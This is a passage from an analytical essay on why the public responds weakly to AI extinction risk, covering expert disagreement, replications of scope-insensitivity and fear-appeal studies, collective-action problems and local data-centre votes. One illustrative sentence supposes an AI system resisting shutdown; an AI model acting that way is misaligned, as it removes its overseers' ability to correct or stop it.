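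The quarrel over AI risk goes back at least to March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction as an emerging conflict between groups defined partly by identity, one concerned mainly about present harms and the other about future risks. People who have taken sides may be put off by a warning about extinction just because it seems to come from the other camp.

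An experiment tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and found no drop in their concern about those harms. That result only covers what readers worry about. Governments and foundations have fixed budgets, so they could still shift spending from present harms to extinction risk even if nobody's concerns changed.

### What to believe when experts disagree

People who look to experts for an answer will find widely different estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, who thinks it is effectively zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of experts gives an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, while Amodei has estimated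 a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades.

Some of this disagreement arises because the experts were asked different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI directly caused the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population. The 2024 survey of researchers also counted a permanent loss of human power, which might kill nobody. A reader who sees only the headline figures can't tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from differing views of the risk.

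Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to trust either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Pinker calls numerical estimates of extinction "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*).

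Communicators could at least tell people which question each expert answered, but they can't report a consensus on the odds because there isn't one. Yet the disagreement does not justify ignoring the risk. In the exercise run by Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics and concerned experts spent eight weeks together. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned expert put it at 20%. A person who trusted both groups equally would put the chance at about 10%.

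### Whether disbelief is a bias

People who are sure of the risk sometimes treat doubt as a psychological problem. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls many sceptics "deniers" and tries to understand the causes of their view in order to overcome it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Such explanations break Yudkowsky's rule that one should first show that opponents have their facts wrong, and they beg the question if the only evidence of bias is disagreement.

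A charge of bias is fair when the reasoning would be faulty whether or not AI is dangerous. Many people in the 2023 survey seemed to think that because AI could not cause extinction yet, nobody needed to worry about it yet. That does not follow if precautions take years to prepare. But Rethink Priorities acknowledged that respondents might have had unstated beliefs, such as that there would be time to respond later.

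The result of the eight-week exercise is harder to explain by bias or poor communication. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned experts 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were also fairly similar, at 30% and 40%. But the sceptics' estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 0.10% and barely moved, and the concerned experts' estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, in some cases for reasons unrelated to the discussions.

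The two groups disagreed largely about how to judge an event without precedent. The sceptics thought rapid extinction unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned experts reasoned from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true, but neither group could point to a past case that matched superintelligent AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, likewise found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their moral values.

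Such a gap can persist even when both sides see the same evidence and respond to it in the same way. Suppose a doubter starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a believer starts with odds of 1 to 4. Both then watch an AI system resist being shut down, and both judge that this is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, each multiplies their odds by five. The doubter now puts the chance at about 0.5% and the believer at about 56%.

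This does not prove that the sceptics' starting point was sound, and their record on AI progress gives them reason to trust it less. It does not rule out psychology either. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much hard-to-articulate worldviews or motives unrelated to the truth shaped both groups' beliefs. Their 22 participants were unusually well informed, while most people who doubt the risk have never spent 80 hours studying it.

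Disbelief may affect action less than either side thinks. One participant in the sceptical group wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Robbins points out that Pinker and Alexander, despite their long public argument, both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

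## Why larger and more distant dangers do not produce stronger feeling

Some people accept the argument that AI could kill everyone and still feel almost nothing about it. This matters because, as *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* argues, people make little use of information in their judgments and decisions when it carries no feeling.

The Human-limits explanation depends mainly on this step, but most of the experiments behind it are about charity and disaster relief. Other researchers repeated some of the best-known experiments with far more people and did not get the same results.

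### Insensitivity to large numbers

The best-known case of scope insensitivity is the study of birds drowning in oil ponds that Yudkowsky cited. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, 2010) reports that in 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia and asked what they would pay to cover the ponds with nets. Each of the 1,205 people in this part of the study was given only one figure for the number of birds, either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The average offer for 20,000 birds was $78, slightly less than for 2,000, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

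The shoppers had nothing to compare their number with, and someone who reads only about 20,000 birds cannot easily tell whether that is a lot. The researchers also dropped 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or objected to paying at all. They estimated that the small rise at 200,000 birds would be statistically significant only if the groups were at least twice as large. Concern may therefore have risen a little, but nowhere near a hundredfold.

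Desvousges and colleagues drew a conclusion about surveys rather than compassion. They found that the amounts people state in surveys do not follow the pattern economic theory predicts for real values. Economists still argue over this finding, and Whitehead (2024) defends the surveys' standard methods against later criticism from Desvousges.

Psychic numbing is the related idea that each further death adds less feeling than the one before. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane to refugee camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for a camp of 11,000 people and 4.54 for a camp of 250,000. They chose to send the plane in 93% of cases involving the small camp and 59% of those involving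 the large one.

In another of their experiments, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students saw three treatments and their results side by side, more than 60% chose whichever saved the most lives.

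Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 people. The plane experiment gave the same result both times. In the other experiment, students had originally favoured aid to a small camp more than aid to a large one when they weighed each against a road or jobs programme, but all three repeats found the opposite.

The difference may come from the information people had. Students in the plane experiment read that the aid would raise the share of the need met from, for example, 5% to 50% in a small camp but only from 5% to 7% in a large one. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) found that the proportion rescued is the easiest feature to judge when people see one project by itself. The best-supported finding is therefore the fairly narrow one that people who see one case at a time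 respond weakly to the number of lives saved and strongly to the percentage.

Judging by percentages could make people care either more or less about extinction. Preventing it would save 100% of those at risk. But most safety measures would only make extinction somewhat less likely. Lowering the chance from 5% to 4.9% would save eight million lives on average, but the change looks like almost nothing.

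Researchers also disagree about what causes numbing. An article published by the British Academy traces it to experience. Events with few deaths are common and events with very many are rare, so people learn to tell small death tolls apart but not large ones. This predicts that the same disaster will shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths. In 2011, Cameron and Payne tested another explanation, that people hold back feelings they are capable of having.

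Numbing also does not have to explain all inaction over mass death. The Psychologist reports a talk in which Slovic asked why the world did nothing while 800,000 people died in Rwanda in 100 days. Slovic's experiments concern numbing, but in the talk he also named danger, cost, racism, distance and the tendency of each country to leave it to others to act.

### How far feeling might lag behind the number of deaths

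A simple formula illustrates what numbing could mean for extinction. Suppose felt concern is v(N) = N^b, where N is the number of deaths and b is between 0 and 1. If b were 1, concern would grow in proportion to deaths. The smaller b is, the sooner the curve flattens.

Take b = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration. A disaster that kills 1,000 people then produces 7.9 units of concern, and one that kills all eight billion produces 935. Deaths have risen eight million times and concern only 118 times. The result depends heavily on b:

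| b | Concern at 1,000 deaths | Concern at 8 billion deaths | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 89,443 | 2,828 times |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 935 | 118 times |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 4.9 times |
| 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 1.4 times |

The bottom row roughly matches the bird study, where a hundredfold increase raised the average offer by 10%. For wars, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's impressions of death tolls fitted an exponent of 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (The paper puts it at three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.)

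Numbing alone does not predict indifference. Suppose a person gives extinction a 5% chance and reduces their concern in proportion. With b = 0.3, that leaves about 47 units of concern, six times as much as for a disaster certain to kill 1,000 people. With b = 0.1, it leaves only half a unit, and the certain disaster feels four times worse. So anyone who attributes weak concern about AI to numbing has to show that b is very small for this danger.

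The exponent also changes with how the losses are presented. In the war experiment, it rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people read the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, so the numbing almost vanished. This favours the Communication explanation, although a campaigner can't easily present extinction as a daily death toll if it might happen all at once.

A power function may even overstate how strongly people respond to large numbers of victims, because it never declines. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes cases in which compassion falls as the number of victims grows. Slovic (2024) likewise argues in *Valuing life* that people vigorously protect a single life at risk, but that the life loses its value to them when it is one of many. The experiments behind these claims involve far fewer than eight billion people, so extending any curve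 to that number is a guess.

### Single victims and distant events

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a particular person more readily than a statistic. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, reported it even when people knew nothing about the victim except that the victim had already been chosen. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared appeals for Rokia, a girl living in poverty in Mali, with appeals that gave the number of people in need. Rokia's story drew considerably larger donations, and adding the statistics to it reduced them. People who were taught about the identifiable victim effect gave less to Rokia but no more in response to the statistics.

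Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the study and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that whether people saw an identified victim explained an estimated 0.0% of the variation in the results, and at most about 0.3%. If the original finding had held up and also applied to AI, appeals on behalf of eight billion anonymous victims would be hopeless, and explaining the bias would only make matters worse.

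*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, which repeated a different experiment with 2,003 people, also did not find the effect. It distinguishes whether people know who the victim is from whether there is only one victim. People could therefore still respond weakly to growing numbers of victims even if names and photographs have no effect.

These failures remove a popular reason for thinking that people can't care about extinction. They also weaken the case for telling the story of one named person, which is a popular remedy. PauseAI's advice to talk about friends and family may still be sound, since the experiments tested concern for strangers.

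Psychological distance, meaning how far away something feels in time, space, social relation or likelihood, has had a similar history. According to construal level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly. A year before a friend's wedding they think about love and celebration, and the day before they think about what to wear. If the theory is right, people think of AI catastrophe in vague terms because it seems remote and unlikely, and making it feel closer would make it more vivid.

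*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing things either tomorrow or next year, then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each action. The original experiment had found a large difference between the two groups, 0.92 standard deviations. The new one found a difference of 0.08, or about a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19.

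The effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04 for distance in space, and it was 0.03 for likelihood. Social distance had an effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for many of the abstract answers also sounding more positive.

Defenders of the theory dispute this. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions, and presents a new experiment in which distance in time did matter. But inattention seems unlikely to explain the failure, because excluding the roughly 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check barely changed the results. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate when repeated with a total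 of 6,513 people.

Distance may still affect how much people care, since Calderon and colleagues measured only how abstractly people think. Studies of climate change come closer to that question because they ask people directly how distant the danger feels. But the theory no longer offers much reason to expect that a nearer date or a more local example will make AI risk vivid.

People may also place the danger too far in the future because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large something becomes when it keeps doubling. If a measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after one year and 1,024 after five. Someone who expects the first year's gain of 3 to repeat every year will predict 16 for year five.

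That mistake affects people's beliefs about timing before it affects their feelings, and a speaker can correct it by giving the right figure. It is a mistake only if the doubling continues. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may have misjudged exponential growth, but they may equally have understood the trend and expected it to slow.

### When the danger includes oneself

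Most of these experiments asked people to help strangers or animals while they themselves were safe. People who believe that AI could kill everyone see themselves, their children and their friends as possible victims, so they don't need a photograph to identify someone at risk. They can also fear for their own lives without being able to feel the scale of eight billion deaths.

A donor also gives up money, whereas a voter who supports a safety law may give up almost nothing and so might act on much weaker feeling. But people warned about AI may push away thoughts of their own death, which a donor to refugees has less reason to do.

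Self-interest, however, gives people only limited reason to fear extinction, because a person dies only once, no matter how many others die too. For someone who cares only about staying alive, a 1% chance of extinction is no worse than a 1% chance of a fatal car crash, and much less worrying than heart disease. For someone who also cares about their family of five, five lives are at stake. Fear for oneself and one's family could therefore make people as worried about AI as they are about other personal dangers, but any further concern has to come from caring about strangers or humanity's future.

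### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and 78% called it bad. The average rating of the need to prevent it was 6.0 out of 7. The researchers then examined whether people think extinction is uniquely bad, meaning far worse than a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors to rebuild.

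One study adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Someone who cares mainly about the deaths should pick the first difference, which is four times as many deaths, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should pick the second, because only extinction ends that future.

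Other participants saw altered versions. Some read about zebras instead of people, and some about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Another group saw the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but would have no future if everyone died. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

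The table shows the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad. The right-hand column comes from 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
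| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

A few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share in both countries. That is hard to explain if people are permanently unable to grasp what extinction means. It seems more likely that they don't think about the distant future until someone mentions it, which a communicator can do.

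But the reminder came close to stating the argument for the answer the researchers were looking for, so some participants may have gone along with it. They also answered immediately, so it is unclear whether the change would last. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans did not judge extinction uniquely bad. The version with the very good future had a stronger effect, but it changed the facts of the case, and campaigners cannot honestly promise a world without sadness.

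Participants could have given the original answers without any numbing. Someone who counted every death equally would find the step from no deaths to 80% of people dying four times as bad as the step from 80% to 100%. With b = 0.3, it would be about 14 times as bad. Schubert and colleagues think participants overlooked the future partly because they felt strongly for the people who would die, which would be nearly the opposite of numbing. The sterility version supports this explanation in Britain, but among Americans its effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

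People who deny that extinction is uniquely bad are not clearly wrong either, since philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future people matters. Campaigners may not need to persuade them, because someone who thinks losing 80% of humanity would be nearly as bad as losing everyone has ample reason to want to prevent both.

Changing people's beliefs about extinction may not change how highly they prioritize preventing it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median American in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. In China the medians were 15% and 40%.

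The researchers then tried to lower that threshold by asking half of 1,000 Americans about a smaller disaster first, one that would kill a city of one million people. These participants said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. The comparison made the scale of extinction easier to see, and their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But when both groups weighed preventing extinction against issues such as health care and education, on a scale from −3 to +3, their averages were almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.54.

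A 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of a harm by its size did no better. People who took it averaged −0.69 on the same scale, compared with −0.68 for people who did not. Those who took the lesson also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but the large difference between their own two similar comparison groups gives some reason to doubt this. The Americans who received no exercise in January 2023 leaned towards preventing extinction, at 0.54, while those who received no lesson in March leaned towards the other issues, at −0.68. That gap of 1.2 points is about twelve times the difference that the city exercise made. In January, people gave their priorities before estimating how likely extinction was, and in March they gave them afterwards. This change in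 order may or may not have caused the gap.

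## Why worried people often do nothing

Many people who say they fear AI do nothing about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares a survey with a protest. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In February 2026, the largest protest yet specifically about AI safety drew about 300 people in London. The figures come from different countries, and most people don't march for any of their beliefs, but 300 is still very few in a city of nine million.

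Three explanations for why worried people do nothing are often treated as one: the subject is too frightening to think about, they have enough to worry about already, and they feel powerless. However, each calls for a different remedy. A gentler message might help someone who avoids the subject out of fear, but it wouldn't help someone preoccupied with rent, or someone who is listening closely and can't see what to do.

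### Looking away from death

Terror management theory holds that people's knowledge that they will die would cause crippling terror if they had no defences against it. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains that when people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or deny that they are in danger, for example by turning off a news report about death tolls. When the thought is outside their awareness, they cling more tightly to their culture's values and to their self-esteem, which make them feel part of something that will outlast them.

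Some AI campaigners plan their messages around this theory. A forum post, *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, imagines a scientist who copes with anxiety by persuading himself that its cause doesn't exist, and who becomes angry when a journalist asks about extinction. The scientist is fictional, and one reader of the post reported a less dramatic reason for having dismissed the risk. The conclusion had sounded silly, even though the reader found the arguments fairly convincing and had no coherent answer to them.

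The best-known experiments test whether reminders of death make people defend their culture. In 1994, researchers found that Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure the organisers had developed with several of the original researchers, and the rest worked out their own from the published description. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

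The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. But other attempts to replicate the effect have also failed, including those in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, and the experiments in *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023).

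Reviewers disagree about how much of terror management theory survives. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, analysed at least 643 studies and concluded that some had probably found a real effect, though most had too few participants and many individual results may be spurious. They advise researchers to expect a correlation of 0.18, which would mean that reminders of death account for about 3% of the variation in people's responses. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) argues from the same data that the published results provide no credible evidence for the theory. The theory's early step, that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found this effect in a study across 22 laboratories, especially when researchers checked straight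 away.

None of this shows that people face frightening news calmly. Klein and colleagues measured opinions of essays about America, but someone who switches off a programme about AI is avoiding the thought of the danger. Better evidence on avoidance comes from studies of fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. In 89 of the samples, the message used the word "death".

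When researchers measured the results on the same day, messages that mentioned death had moved people towards the recommended attitude or action by 0.16 standard deviations, and messages that did not had moved them by 0.34. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these effects as equal because their margins of error overlap. But the overlap is slight, and in a direct comparison, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in fifty. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first. However, the studies covered different topics, so something other than the mention of death could explain the difference, and even the messages that mentioned death worked on average.

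Avoidance also fits poorly with the polls. Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and people who had persuaded themselves that there was no danger would not say that. Some of the concerned may put AI out of mind until a pollster brings it up, but they don't deny the risk when asked.

### Competing worries

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that worry about one danger reduces worry about others because people have limited emotional resources. For example, fewer Americans reported concern about climate change after the 2008 financial crisis. If the hypothesis is right, people anxious about prices and the war with Iran may have little worry left for AI.

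COVID-19 was an unusually good test of this because it suddenly gave almost everyone a serious new worry. The best support comes from a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people, studied by Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*. Worry about climate change fell between January 2020 and January 2021, but only slightly, and mainly among people born before 1980.

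Elsewhere, concern about climate change held steady or rose. *Despite anxiety about Covid-19, climate change remains a key concern* (Reynolds, 2021) reports on a British panel of 1,858 people surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Their concern barely changed, and they rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. In surveys across 28 European countries, concern about climate change rose a little between 2020 and 2021, and greater fear of COVID-19 was associated with greater concern about the climate.

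*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) studied six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. A similar shift in attention could explain the results of a Twitter study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). As cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. The study presents this as support for a finite pool of worry, but people can stop tweeting angrily about a danger without worrying about it any less.

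If a pandemic barely reduced worry about the climate, the cost of living probably isn't stopping people from worrying about AI. It can still keep AI out of the news and conversation, and lead people to name the economy instead of AI when pollsters ask for the single most important issue.

### Fear with nothing to do

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) sets out the model's steps. People first judge how serious the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they ask whether they could do what the message recommends and whether doing it would work.

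Worried people try to deal with the danger if they think they can. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating them. Witte uses the term "critical point" for the moment when people's sense of the threat starts to outweigh their belief that they can deal with it.

Suppose a person rates the efficacy of sunscreen at 8 out of 10. Warnings that raise their perceived threat of skin cancer from 3 to 7 on the same scale will make them more likely to use it. If they rate their efficacy against AI at 1, almost any convincing warning will push the perceived threat past the critical point, and a more frightening one will produce more denial. Witte lists fallout from nuclear weapons, reactor accidents and DNA technology among the hazards that combine high threat with low efficacy, and AI seems to belong with them.

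But the model doesn't fit political problems well. Witte's examples of successful responses are mostly things people do to protect themselves, such as wearing sunscreen or using condoms. Witte classes angry protests by people living beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial, though a campaigner against the reactor would consider them a success.

The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues supports a weaker version of Witte's claim. On average, fear appeals moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, enough to put the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. So telling people what they can do seems to help a good deal, but frightening them without doing so still worked somewhat. No type of message the researchers examined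 backfired overall. Messages that depicted a lot of fear did about as well as those that depicted moderate fear, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

Another of their results may matter more for AI. Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be changed people's attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while those that also stressed the recipient's own risk did change behaviour. A warning that AI could kill eight billion people makes the severity clear, but it may leave listeners unsure how likely they are to be killed.

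*Threatening communication*, a rival meta-analysis, is closer to Witte's original claim. It covers only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Each had an effect only when the other was high, with effect sizes of 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy. Behaviour is the right outcome for explaining why worried people don't act, but Tannenbaum and colleagues combined it with attitudes and intentions. However, only six studies met the stricter conditions, so neither meta-analysis settles the question.

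Both analyses also cover problems unlike AI. About four-fifths of the samples in the larger one concerned health, and the average participant was 23. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do, but no one can lower their own risk from AI this way. A campaigner therefore can't truthfully offer the kind of efficacy statement that works for cigarettes.

### When doing nothing is reasonable

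A person who feels powerless over AI may be right. Protection from extinction is a public good, meaning that everyone gets it whether or not they helped provide it. Each person can therefore gain by leaving the work to others, even if everyone would be better off if they all did some of it. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

Suppose a strict safety law would cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 5% to 4%. A citizen could campaign for it for about an hour a week, or 50 hours over a year, using time worth $1,000. Suppose this would raise the law's chance of passing by one in ten million. The citizen's own chance of being killed by AI would then fall by one in a billion (0.01 × 0.0000001). If they value their life at $10 million, the benefit to them is worth one cent.

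Stronger belief in the danger hardly changes this. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone without the law, and that the law would prevent it, would still get only $1 of benefit from spending $1,000. A warning can fully persuade and frighten such a person without giving them a selfish reason to act.

The calculation is very different for someone who also cares about strangers. Reducing the risk by one in a billion for eight billion people saves eight lives on average. If that costs $1,000, it comes to $125 per life, far less than most people would spend to save someone in front of them.

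This reply depends on the invented figure of one in ten million. If the true figure were one in ten billion, saving a life would cost $125,000. A citizen who thought the law as likely to do harm as good would have no reason to campaign for it. For the reply to work, people must also be moved by eight lives they will never be able to identify, and the weak response to large numbers suggests that many won't be. Teaching Americans this kind of multiplication did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction.

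Self-interest can't fully explain why worried people do nothing. If people acted only out of self-interest, almost nobody would vote in a national election, yet millions do, out of duty, habit or party loyalty. Voters also have a fixed day and a simple task, which people worried about AI rarely have.

### The votes against data centres

Voters in ten American states had both on 3 November 2026, when they decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

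Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters opposed the development of data centres and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so some residents had done much more than vote.

The votes were about data centres, not extinction. Mahoney cites electricity and water bills, water depletion and air pollution as reasons. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) adds noise, land use and strain on local power grids. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. Some voters may also have feared for humanity, but we can't tell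 from the results how many did.

The votes are more useful as a contrast. Voters had a concrete grievance, a local target and a ballot to cast. Each vote also had more influence on the outcome. In Monterey Park, California, residents approved a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. A resident who thought every possible split equally likely before the vote would have estimated about a 1 in 11,700 chance of casting the deciding vote.

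If a data centre would have cost that household $3,000, voting against it was worth about 26 cents. The half hour spent voting, valued at say $10, is worth about 40 times that benefit. For the citizen campaigning for a safety law, the ratio was 100,000. Concern for the neighbours could easily be enough to make voting worthwhile.

We can't tell from the local votes which difference mattered most, because they differed from AI risk in several ways. The towns were not typical either, since measures like these tend to reach the ballot where people already object, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. But opposition in Ohio extended beyond those towns. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

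People do not always act, even when a danger is close to home and the response is easy. In 1988, American health officials urged most households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. Tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded. According to Witte, they did not think their own homes were at risk. A data centre is harder to overlook than radon, especially for people who blame it for their electricity bills.

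### What campaigners can change

Campaigners can do most about the sense of powerlessness, by asking for one definite action and explaining how it could work. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people could do once (0.43) instead of repeatedly (0.21). So asking people to write to their representative before a particular vote probably works better than asking them to join a movement. Campaigners can also point to past successes, such as ControlAI's report that it has won the support of 112 British lawmakers. But better wording can't make a letter effective if there is no bill to support.

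They have less control over attention. They can prepare for moments when AI is already in the news, but they can't make a war or a rise in prices less newsworthy.

People can cast a binding vote only if an institution provides one. The citizens' initiatives on data centres were possible because local rules let residents put a question on the ballot. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans who want limits on advanced AI depend on Congress to take up a bill and on candidates to disagree about it.

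The AI safety community could build some of the missing institutions itself. A membership organisation reduces the collective-action problem by asking much less of each person. If 10,000 people each gave $20 a year, they could fund $200,000 worth of full-time lobbying. They would still need a reason to pay when others might do it for them, but $20 is much easier to ask of a worried person than 50 hours of their time, worth $1,000.

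## What the AI safety community said in public, and to whom

For most of its history, the AI safety community hardly tried to warn the public, although the Communication explanation suggests that it tried and did it badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, began in 2000 aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to the dangers around 2003. For the next twenty years, MIRI directed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work on the problem.

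### Why the community kept away from the public

Outsiders noticed early that the AI safety community said little to the public. In *MIRI strategy*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one reader asked why MIRI had never made a pamphlet or video for people without technical training. Another answered that pamphlets work for causes like wells in Africa, but that MIRI's ideas were too far from what ordinary people already believed. A third thought the public was the wrong audience, since many of the researchers who might build a dangerous system were still unconvinced.

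In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, brought leading AI developers and academics together in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no media were present, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. An open letter connected with the conference set out research priorities in mild language. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a physicist involved complained that within a day the media were calling it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of inventing a menace that was not in the letter.

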